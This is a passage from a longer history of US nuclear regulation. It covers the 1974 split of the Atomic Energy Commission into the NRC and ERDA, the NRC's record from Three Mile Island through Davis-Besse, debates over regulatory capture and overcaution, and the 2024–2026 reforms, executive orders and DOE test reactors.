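The two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (2025), the first detailed history of the Act's passage, by NRC historian Thomas Wellock and Department of Energy historian Eric Boyle. For the most part, one agency took responsibility for licensed civilian plants and the other for the government's own activities.

| Work | Responsible body from January 1975 |
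|---|---|
| Licensing of commercial reactors | NRC, Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation |
| Licensing of other civilian nuclear facilities; rules for handling, moving and guarding nuclear materials | NRC, Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards |
| Inspection of licensed plants | NRC |
| Research in support of licensing | NRC, Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research |
| Development of new reactors, including the breeder | ERDA |
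| National laboratories and uranium enrichment | ERDA |
| Design and production of nuclear weapons | ERDA |
| Reactors for Navy ships and submarines | ERDA |
| Demonstration reactors for commercial use; new long-term stores for high-level waste | ERDA as operator, NRC as licensing body |

The demonstration reactors and waste storage facilities were the main exception to that division, because the NRC could license them even though they belonged to another federal agency. The Senate committee had pushed for this partly so that regulators would learn about new designs early, which it expected to speed up later commercial licensing.

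Safety research was the most contested item. The administration wanted to leave it with ERDA and let the regulators help set priorities. The committee replied that the separation would be incomplete unless the regulators had their own researchers, and it expected most of the AEC's 54 safety research managers to move. The NRC's planned operating budget for fiscal year 1975 was $125.4 million, including $53 million for safety research. The AEC's whole regulatory operation had cost $54.4 million the year before. The NRC's managers would still send most of their experiments to ERDA's laboratories because the equipment was there.

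ERDA was much larger than the NRC. According to the memo to Ford, it would have $4,193 million and 7,124 employees, against about $140 million and 1,900 for the NRC. It was mostly the old AEC. By the committee's figures, AEC programs supplied about 90 percent of its budget, and roughly 85,000 contractor employees came with them. Weapons work, at $1,542 million, cost more than all the civilian energy programs ERDA inherited from the AEC. The committee worried that nuclear engineers would dominate the agency, so it wrote in minimum funding for other kinds of energy and a warning against "unwarranted priority" for any one technology.

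### How independent the NRC was on paper

The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Act allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The AEC's commissioners had held office on similar terms, so formal independence from the president hardly changed. The important difference was that the NRC's commissioners, unlike the AEC's, were not responsible for developing reactors.

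Congress also began to fund the regulators separately from the developers. A commissioner who wanted more inspectors no longer had to take the money from a reactor program. The White House budget office still reviewed the request, and a president who favored nuclear power could still cut it.

The NRC inherited, unchanged, the AEC's power to stop a plant. It could refuse a license, attach conditions to it, or suspend or revoke it, under the same standard of adequate protection. Congress changed who applied that standard but did not make it stricter or clearer.

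Congress did strengthen the regulators' access to information. The Act required people in charge at licensed plants and their suppliers to report serious defects and violations, and penalized those who knowingly failed to do so. The NRC had to report abnormal events at licensed plants to Congress every quarter and promptly tell the public about each one. This duty would not have covered the AEC's unpublished 1965 accident estimate, because it applied only to events that had already happened.

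The Senate committee also wanted to give safety officials direct access to the commissioners by replacing the single director of regulation with three directors of equal rank, for reactors, materials and research. It put materials on the same level as reactors because an internal AEC study had found that protection against theft of privately held bomb-grade material was "entirely inadequate". The final Act kept all three offices.

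Nearly all the staff came from the AEC's regulatory side, so the NRC began with the same people, habits and unfinished safety questions. A shortage of experts was no longer much of a concern, since by 1974 the AEC had about 1,400 people in regulation alone. It was harder to settle who would weigh risk against benefit. The committee responded by requiring the new commission to assess the benefits, costs and risks of commercial nuclear power in an annual report. But a commission without promotional duties could not decide how much nuclear power the country needed, and that decision passed to the president, Congress and the utilities.

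### The weapons plants

The act transferred the weapons complex, the government-owned laboratories and plants that made nuclear weapons, to ERDA, and no one outside the agency judged its safety. ERDA's assistant administrator for environment and safety held the same rank as the one for defense programs, and both reported to the administrator, who was responsible for delivering the weapons.

Congress's debate about the weapons program in 1974 was over which agency should own it. Some members doubted that an agency created to find new sources of energy should also make bombs. The Senate committee heard from a Pentagon official and from General Edward Giller, who ran the AEC's weapons programs. The committee's bill ordered a one-year study of whether to transfer the work to the Defense Department. ERDA and the Pentagon later recommended leaving it where it was, in part because the weapons laboratories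 also did important energy research.

Safety at the plants got no comparable attention. The committee wrote that the weapons work would continue "in much the same manner as is now the case in the AEC". It did not explain why a conflict of duties that disqualified the AEC from regulating private reactors was acceptable at government reactors. Giller's testimony on safeguards was about private industry. He told the senators that commercial plutonium would eventually exceed the government's supply, including the plutonium in weapons.

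Congress did consider having the NRC license ERDA's property. The committee extended licensing to demonstration reactors and future waste stores but exempted existing waste facilities, including the tanks in which the weapons program had stored its liquid waste for decades. Members may have had secrecy or defense needs in mind, but the committee made neither argument in its published case for the new regulator. This evidence suggests that Congress took self-regulation of the weapons plants for granted.

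One likely reason the separation did not extend to weapons plants is that outsiders had little means of challenging them. The pressure for separation had come from license hearings, lawsuits and scientists who obtained the AEC's documents. Weapons plants had no licenses to contest, their neighbors could not question the engineers under oath, and much of the relevant information was secret.

### The next reorganizations

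ERDA lasted less than three years. President Carter signed the law creating the Department of Energy (DOE) in August 1977, and on 1 October the new department absorbed ERDA, the Federal Energy Administration and the Federal Power Commission. The weapons complex had again moved to a new agency, still without outside safety oversight. A Department of Energy (2025) notice about *Atomic Fission* quotes Boyle as saying that in recent years more than two-thirds of the department's budget has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, including the current stockpile and the cleanup of old sites.

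The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also ended in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, written when Congress was considering a similar committee for intelligence, repeats a description of it as one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. But Anderson and Holifield had retired, and other members of Congress had come to see the committee as a promoter of the industry it oversaw. The House took away its power over legislation in January, and Congress abolished it later that year, giving up its own combination of promotion and oversight two years after splitting the AEC. Several committees divided its work. The armed services committees, which took over the weapons program, were mainly interested in whether the military got its warheads.

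Wellock and Boyle end their history in the early 1980s, after both the NRC and DOE had survived attempts to dismantle them. Ronald Reagan had campaigned on abolishing DOE, and in 1982 he proposed moving most of it, including the weapons complex, to the Department of Commerce. Congress did not pass the plan, so DOE kept both the weapons plants and the job of judging their safety.

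## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety record after the split

A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down a little over four years after the NRC opened. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), Walker calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. It is an imperfect test of the 1974 split, because the AEC approved the reactor's construction in 1969 and the NRC licensed it to operate in 1978. Still, anyone who expected a separate regulator to catch what the AEC had missed had to explain why the NRC didn't.

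### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

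A light in the control room went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, and the operators mistakenly concluded that it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. But the operators judged how much water the reactor held from a gauge on the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Steam forming elsewhere was pushing the water in that tank upward, so the gauge read high while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency flow. The water boiled away from the top of the core, and about half the fuel melted.

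The containment kept in nearly all the dangerous material. Later estimates put the average dose for the two million people living nearby at about one millirem, a fifth of the yearly target the AEC had proposed in 1971 for a plant's closest neighbors. The accident did far more damage to public trust. Around 140,000 people left the area. Over the weekend, NRC officials feared that hydrogen in the reactor might explode, until other engineers pointed out that the reactor contained no free oxygen to burn it.

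Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed twelve people to investigate it under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, agreed that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause, because the operators' training was greatly deficient and they could have read their written procedures as instructions to do what they did.

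### The earlier warnings

The same kind of valve had stuck open on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut off the emergency cooling. The fuel was not damaged, because the reactor was running at only about 9 percent power and the operators found the open valve after some twenty minutes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox recognized that they had been lucky. The Kemeny Commission found that he wrote a memo thirteen months before Three Mile Island, urging the company in the strongest terms to give operators clear instructions, but the company sent none.

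People at the NRC had also recognized parts of the problem before the Three Mile Island accident. In January 1978 Sanford Israel, a reviewer on its staff, drafted a note about how the pressurizer gauge could mislead operators into shutting off cooling. The note circulated among his colleagues, but nobody sent it to operating plants. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority who also advised the NRC's reactor safeguards committee, had worked out the same problem on paper. James Creswell, an NRC inspector in the Midwest, spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in what had happened at Davis-Besse. He finally took his concerns to two commissioners six days before the accident.

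Nothing in these episodes shows that NRC officials suppressed a warning to protect the industry. They seem to have had no routine for learning from reactors they had already licensed. Babcock & Wilcox failed in much the same way, and the 1974 Act did not change how a manufacturer handled its engineers' memos.

### What the investigators said about promotion

The Kemeny Commission concluded that preventing another accident like Three Mile Island would take fundamental changes in the NRC's organization, procedures and practices, "and above all" in its attitudes. It also found that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes favored the industry's convenience over safety. For example, the NRC labeled some problems "generic", meaning that they affected many plants. The label was often accurate, but it also let the staff postpone a decision while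 they licensed the next plant.

Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer who led a separate inquiry for the NRC, reported in January 1980 and put more of the blame on management. He thought nobody was really running the agency, because five commissioners shared authority over a staff that worked in other buildings. Both inquiries recommended replacing the commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more control over the staff in 1980.

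Promotional attitudes could survive the split because the AEC's regulators brought their methods to the NRC. The AEC had classified each part of a plant as important to safety or not, and its reviewers closely examined only the important parts. The relief valve was classified as not important to safety because operators could close another valve behind it. NRC reviewers kept these categories, so they gave the valve little attention even though its failure had already caused trouble.

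The NRC's regulators also inherited an idea of what a serious accident looked like. The AEC's long hearings on emergency cooling had concerned the break of a huge pipe. A break that large happens too fast for people to respond, so engineers designed machines to handle it. Regulators and the industry came to assume that a plant that could survive a large break could survive anything smaller. But small leaks are more common, and they give operators time to make mistakes. Roger Mattson, the head of the NRC's systems safety division, testified that his colleagues had thought of the operator as "a force for good" who could only improve matters. The AEC's critics had also concentrated on large breaks, so promotion alone doesn't explain why small leaks were neglected.

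Licensing also brought the NRC most of its work and prestige. At the time of the accident, the country had 72 operating reactors and another 92 with construction permits. Reviewers who had spent their careers getting designs approved turned to the next application. The Kemeny Commission observed that years of operation without evidence of harm to the public had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction. Officials could sincerely hold that conviction without caring whether the industry grew, so ending the commissioners' duty to promote nuclear power could not make their staff suspicious of it.

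### Reforms after 1979

The NRC responded with many new requirements for operator training, control room design, emergency planning and instruments. Three of these measures changed who monitored the plants.

Resident inspectors work full-time at a plant and live nearby, whereas the AEC had relied on inspectors who visited from regional offices. The NRC approved the resident program in 1977 and began placing inspectors in 1978, but it had none at Three Mile Island when the accident occurred. It then extended the program to every site. The independent regulator therefore deserves some of the credit, because it had started the reform before the accident.

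In 1979 the NRC also created an office to study reports from operating plants, kept it separate from the licensing staff, and hired Michelson to run it. The accident explains this reform much better than the split does, since the NRC had gone four years after the split without such an office. In 1999 the NRC closed the office and divided its work among other parts of the agency.

The utilities themselves created the third body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979, after an accident at one company's plant had threatened the future of everyone else's. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant. They give the grade to the company's executives but do not publish it. Insurers consider the grades when setting premiums, and executives see how their plants compare with their rivals'. The institute cannot revoke a license,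 and the companies it inspects pay for it, so it would score badly on the formal tests of independence.

At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, the institute complained about poor management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant shut. The institute's president then pressed the utility's directors to act, and its top executives left in 1988. The industry's inspectors had little influence on the company until a regulator used its power to close the plant. Had the AEC still existed, it could have issued the same order, but it would have been closing a working example of the technology it also had to promote.

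### Safety indicators since the 1980s

Operating records improved a great deal. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about half a dozen times a year. Since about 2000, the average has been below one. The NRC also counts "significant events", such as a serious failure of safety equipment or unexpected plant behavior. These averaged about two per reactor in 1985 and fewer than one for every ten reactors by the end of the 1990s.

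A third indicator measures how close an event came to damaging a core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events by conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that further equipment failures or human errors would have damaged the fuel, given the failures that actually occurred. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. For a fault that went unnoticed for a period, analysts estimate how much it raised the chance of core damage during that time.

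The events with the highest estimated chance of core damage happened in the NRC's early years. In March 1975, two months after the agency opened, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment, and NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage at about one in five. No event since 1979 has come near that figure. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports from power plants for 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 at the first screening and examined 24 as potential precursors. Both totals had risen from the year before but stayed close to their historical lows.

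In 1995 Congress changed the NRC's reports on abnormal occurrences from quarterly to yearly. NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) defines an abnormal occurrence as an unscheduled event that the NRC considers significant for public health or safety. The Federal Register (2026) notice of that report lists none at a commercial power plant in fiscal year 2025. In its yearly assessments for 2025, the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 operating reactors in its highest category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Plants in that category get only the basic level of inspection.

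The absence of a meltdown at an American power reactor since 1979 is limited evidence of safety. On a rough count, American reactors ran for about 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for about 4,600 since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed and exactly one meltdown of this kind had occurred, it would have had about a one in ten chance of falling in the first 500 reactor-years, so luck alone could have produced the same history. A common statistical rule estimates the highest plausible accident rate, at 95 percent confidence, by dividing three by the number of trials without an accident. This gives about one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every sixteen years for a fleet of 95. The true rate is probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from lesser events such as shutdowns and accident precursors.

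Those signs don't favor the 1974 split as the main cause. Most of the improvement came after Three Mile Island, in the 1980s and 1990s, when the NRC, the industry's institute and the companies were all changing at once. The accident destroyed a nearly new reactor and left its owner with a cleanup that cost about $1 billion. Companies also earned more by keeping their plants running. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and have produced around 90 percent since the early 2000s. Managers who want high output will work hard to prevent automatic shutdowns even if no regulator asks them to. The split may have made the NRC readier to demand expensive changes, but there are no similar American reactors under a combined agency to compare with.

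### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, where the relief valve had stuck in 1977, came to the NRC's attention again in 2001. Control rods enter this type of reactor through metal tubes, or nozzles, in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the fuel. Early that year, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running partway around some nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside could eject the nozzle and leave a hole in the vessel. The NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting.

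FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to delay the inspection until it shut the plant for refueling at the end of March 2002. Inspecting earlier meant an extra shutdown and lost electricity sales. NRC staff prepared an order to close the plant by 31 December 2001. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, points out that inspectors had already found cracks at every other American plant like Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC shelved the order and accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

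The plant shut down for refueling that day (NRC, 2002), and nozzle inspections then revealed severe damage to the lid. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and eaten a cavity roughly the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressure. NRC analysts later estimated that the damage had raised the chance of core damage over the previous year by about six in a thousand, which made the incident a significant precursor. The plant had held the NRC's top performance grade shortly before, which is a reason for caution about the 2025 grades.

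The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, investigates the agency from within and reports to both Congress and the commissioners. On 30 December 2002 he reported that the staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, according to ENR, an engineering trade magazine. Bell also found that the staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. Under that standard, a plant can keep running when evidence is missing, even if it is missing because the owner hasn't inspected.

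Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of Bell's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He called what the staff had allowed a "slight delay". The NRC published the letter with a point-by-point rebuttal in *Notice to Editors* (2003). The staff maintained that they had weighed the extra risk of a few weeks' operation and found it acceptable.

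Meserve had a point about the length of the delay. The acid had been corroding the lid for years, so an inspection in December would have found nearly the same hole. But FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that its employees had given the NRC false information about past inspections of the lid, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC staff might have insisted on the December inspection if they had known the truth.

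But neither point answers Bell's charge about motive. A federal appeals court had held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, only when it considers improvements beyond that level. If the staff thought that an uninspected lid fell short of adequate protection, FirstEnergy's losses should not have affected the date. If they thought the plant was adequately safe, it is hard to see why they drafted an order to close it. They could have changed their minds in good faith as FirstEnergy supplied more data, some of it false. Still, Bell's finding is at least plausible, and it makes Davis-Besse uncomfortably similar to the Fermi case of 1956, when Commissioner Vance worried about delaying an important program. The NRC had no program of its own to delay in 2001, but the owner's schedule seems to have had much the same influence.

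Davis-Besse also showed how slowly the NRC learned. In 2004 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. It reported that both agencies had already identified problems in NRC programs that contributed to the incident, and that those problems remained two years later.

### The charge of capture

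Political scientists use the term "capture" for a regulator's drift toward serving those it regulates. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had accused the NRC of this before the corrosion came to light. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, based on a two-year investigation, argues that for nearly twenty years the NRC had yielded to the industry and let significant safety problems persist. Since the 1990s the NRC has also collected most of its budget in fees from the companies it licenses. The fees give those companies limited influence, because Congress sets the amount and a company can't withhold its fee after an unwelcome ruling.

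Some of the critics' best evidence came from the Millstone plant in Connecticut. For years its operators removed all the fuel from one reactor during refueling faster than the plant's license allowed, and NRC staff knew about the practice and tolerated it. The agency acted only after an engineer, George Galatis, took the matter outside normal channels, and *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. The NRC then required a vote of the commissioners before any of Millstone's three reactors could restart. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, and the owner retired the oldest.

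A fully captured agency would not have done that, or kept Davis-Besse closed for two years after workers found the hole. The NRC could impose heavy losses on a company, but at Millstone and Davis-Besse it did so after the problem had become public, having given the owner the benefit of the doubt until then. Shared assumptions and reluctance to order a costly shutdown on incomplete evidence explain that pattern better than a wish to serve the industry. Moving regulators into a separate agency is also less likely to correct these causes, since the NRC's staff had already worked in one for 25 years when they shelved the Davis-Besse order.

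## Whether the separate regulator became too cautious

POGO and the NRC's own inspector general accused the agency of going too easy on the industry. Utilities, reactor designers and some economists have long complained that it is too strict. They argue that a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power will keep demanding more safety than anyone needs. Congress partly accepted this complaint in 2024, and President Trump accepted nearly all of it in 2025.

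### The case against a safety-only regulator

The NRC's commissioners will have to explain themselves to Congress if they approve a reactor that later melts down, but hardly anyone will notice if the agency asks for so much that a company gives up on a sound design. The safest choice for a reviewer's career is therefore to ask for one more analysis. Reviewers at the AEC had the opposite incentive, because they worked for people who could see a delay but not the accident it prevented.

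Excessive caution can also kill people, because a utility that gives up on a reactor may burn coal instead. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate a coal plant in its place would cause nearly 200 deaths a year. A plant with good filters would cause fewer, and there would be none if the utility did not need the electricity.

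The NRC's own rules add to the problem. "Adequate protection" has no numerical threshold, so a reviewer can't show that a plant has met one. The NRC has also billed companies by the hour for its reviews, so they pay more when a review takes longer.

The NRC put some limits on itself in the 1980s. It set a goal that living near a reactor should add no more than a tenth of one percent to a person's risk of accidental death. It also required its staff to justify the cost of any improvement beyond adequate protection that they demanded at an existing plant.

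### Construction costs

In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office compared the estimated and actual costs of 75 reactors. Its figures are in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude interest.

| Construction began | Reactors | Average estimate | Average actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 |
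| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 |

Reactors begun in 1974 and 1975 cost almost four times as much as those begun in 1966 and 1967. But the earliest group also cost twice its estimates, and utilities finished most of those reactors before the NRC existed. Many of the later reactors got their permits from the AEC and then spent years under the NRC, so the table can't show which agency's rules made them expensive. It also can't show that rules were the cause, because utilities were building much larger reactors than anyone had experience with.

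In a 2016 article in *Energy Policy*, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus grouped American reactors by when construction began and whether it was finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Among reactors finished before the accident, costs rose by about 23 percent a year between those begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Costs rose by 5 to 10 percent a year among reactors still under construction at the time, but from a much higher starting point. The steepest growth therefore began under the AEC. Critics objected that the study left out interest, a cost that grows when a regulator causes delay.

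The energy economist Charles Komanoff tried to isolate the effect of regulation on reactor costs in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). He found that the real cost of newly finished reactors rose 142 percent between 1971 and 1978, against 68 percent for coal plants. He thought regulators had tightened the rules as reactors multiplied, to keep the total risk of an accident from growing too, so his statistical model used the size of the nuclear industry as a proxy for regulation. But many other things also changed as the industry grew, including the supply of experienced engineers and welders, and the model can't separate their effects from those of regulation.

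Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, went further in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), blaming changing rules for quadrupling the cost of a reactor beyond inflation. By his figures, new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent. These increases are too small to explain a quadrupled cost, and Cohen attributed much of the rest to rules that changed during construction, so that crews had to tear out finished work and wait for new drawings while interest mounted. This certainly happened, but crews also have to redo work when a company starts building before its engineers have completed the design, as many companies did.

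A 2020 article in *Joule* by Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues broke down the cost of nuclear plants by component. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising workers. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent sites, labor productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. These findings are the best evidence that much of the problem lay in how companies built the plants. However, the extra concrete that a rule required is easier to count than the supervisors who were there because the NRC required paperwork on every weld.

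Companies working under the same rules also got very different results. Florida Power & Light finished its second St. Lucie reactor in 1983, after about six years, for about $1.4 billion. The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on Shoreham, a reactor of similar size, and never operated it commercially, partly because the county refused to take part in evacuation planning.

France offers some support for the critics. Its nuclear safety service was part of the industry ministry in the 1970s and 1980s, and French reactor construction costs rose much more slowly than American ones. But a single state-owned utility built France's reactors in long, nearly identical series, which could easily account for the difference.

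All of these studies measured the cost of reactors, but none measured the benefits of the rules. For example, the NRC's fire protection rules after Browns Ferry were expensive, but nobody knows how many serious fires they prevented. A rule is excessive only if it costs more than the harm it prevents, so rising costs can't by themselves prove that the NRC was too cautious.

### Canceled orders and slow reviews

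American reactor orders collapsed too early for the NRC's caution to have been the cause. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, the agency's first year, and they eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but it stopped growing in 1974, after the oil embargo, and utilities found that they had planned more capacity than they needed. When the Energy Information Administration, a government statistics agency, reviewed about 100 cancellations in 1983, utilities most often cited slower growth in demand, followed by trouble raising money. Regulation may have contributed to the financing trouble, because expensive safety rules made it harder to raise money.

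The evidence on licensing times supports the critics more. Southern Company applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia and got its license almost four years later. Construction then took until 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, so even an instant license would not have made those reactors cheap. Slow reviews are a bigger obstacle for a small company with a new design, which has to pay for its application before it has anything to sell. NuScale, an Oregon company, spent about $500 million preparing its first application, and the NRC took from 2017 to January 2023 to certify the design. A group of Utah utilities canceled the first NuScale project later that year because the expected price of its power had risen too much. There is no record of the designs that engineers abandoned because they couldn't raise enough money to apply.

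There is therefore good evidence that safety rules raised costs under both agencies. The 1974 split is much harder to blame, because costs were already rising quickly before it and orders collapsed for other reasons. Congress and the White House still later changed the regulator.

### The ADVANCE Act

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The act gave the NRC a year to update its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The agency adopted a new statement in January 2025 that commits it to "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Senator Shelley Moore Capito credits the wording to commissioners David Wright, a Republican, and Bradley Crowell, a Democrat, in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to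 Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*.

This falls just short of a duty to promote, because the standard of adequate protection stayed the same, the word "unnecessarily" implies that some limits are necessary, and the NRC does not have to build or fund anything. But the staff now have an official reason to consider a reactor's benefits while they judge its safety. At an NRC briefing, Mike King, the executive director for operations, described enabling the deployment of advanced reactors as something the agency "has been called upon" to do.

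### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four orders on nuclear energy. One of them, Executive Order 14300, faulted the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for how this harmed the country. It gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide whether old ones could keep running. It told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, which Gofman and Tamplin had used. It set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the agency to finish a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

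The NRC has completed several reforms. According to a GAO (2026) review, its 2026 fee rule puts fixed caps on what it charges for services, which should ease the problem with hourly billing. On 3 November 2026 it published a rule setting stricter timetables for contested license hearings. The rule also ends the requirement that NRC staff provide a hearing file, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), although the agency dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers. In 1972, outsiders brought the dispute over emergency cooling into the open because they could question the AEC's experts at length, and that will be harder in a hearing with less disclosure and a fixed end date.

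On 17 November the NRC also cut back the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that doubted the Fermi reactor in 1956. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the change will focus the members on novel and important safety questions. They can still review new reactors but will have less power to raise problems they haven't been asked about.

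Going by Newsroom America's dates, the biggest part of the revision, an overhaul of the rules for licensing and overseeing reactors, was still a proposal on 11 September. That left about ten weeks to consider public comments and write the final version.

E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that DOE officials sit on the NRC steering board carrying out the order, and that the White House is leading the revision. Congress tried to end this kind of influence in 1974.

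The deadlines matter most when the evidence is incomplete. They don't require approval, but a reviewer who still lacks a test result in the seventeenth month must either refuse a company that has spent millions or accept its promise to do the test later. The AEC accepted such a promise from the Fermi reactor's owners.

### Removing commissioners

Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, in June 2025 without stating a cause, although the 1974 Act required one. A year later the Supreme Court undermined that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a nearly identically worded protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

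The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that Trump had lawfully fired an FTC commissioner for not sharing his priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent, except for its observation about agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power" (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026). The ruling was not about the NRC, but the NRC issues licenses, inspects plants and fines their owners, so it would be hard to argue that it exercises no executive power. The president can now very probably fire its commissioners at will.

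There is a respectable argument for letting the president remove commissioners. Roberts wrote that officials whom the president can remove stay accountable to him, and he to the public, in a passage quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An elected president has a better claim than five appointed experts to weigh the risk of reactors against the need for them. But the president also runs DOE and has set targets for new reactors, and a commissioner who votes against a new reactor now risks her job. When a congressman asked in April 2026 whether the NRC's independence was critical to the future of nuclear energy, all five commissioners agreed that it was, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*.

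### Test reactors without an NRC license

Another of the May 2025 orders, Executive Order 14301, told DOE to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of starting all three by 4 July 2026. DOE chose eleven projects from ten companies in August 2025. The companies cover their own costs, and DOE, rather than the NRC, regulates the reactors.

Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an enthusiastic commentary on the program, lists five steps in DOE's process. A company signs a partnership agreement and then a nuclear safety design agreement. It submits a preliminary safety analysis and later a final one. DOE then checks that the company is ready to operate before fuel loading can begin.

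The Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had met the goal when a third reactor reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 30 June. A fourth followed on 4 July and a fifth in August. Two experiments at a government research center in Nevada brought the total to seven new small designs by late November. Three more were close, including a reactor from the company Radiant that the department has cleared for full power if it passes its readiness review.

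This was very fast. NPR reported in Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) that DOE had completely rewritten its safety and security standards to make approval easier. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told NPR that the program was "taking us back to the 1950s".

The reactors' small size is a good reason for a lighter review. One of them, in the Utah desert, was producing tens of kilowatts of heat in June. Thirty kilowatts is a hundred-thousandth of the output of a 3,000-megawatt reactor, and the stock of dangerous fission products is roughly proportional to output. The case for a lighter review is weaker for larger reactors. Last Energy's pilot in Texas uses the full-size core of a 20-megawatt commercial design, and DOE approved its final safety analysis in October.

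Small test reactors can also make later ones safer. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that American companies got into trouble by using their first commercial plant as the first real test of a design. In 1956, the safeguards committee similarly advised the AEC that a prototype should come before the Fermi reactor. The program's critics therefore have a weaker case against building test reactors than against letting the department judge their safety, since it had promised them by a certain date.

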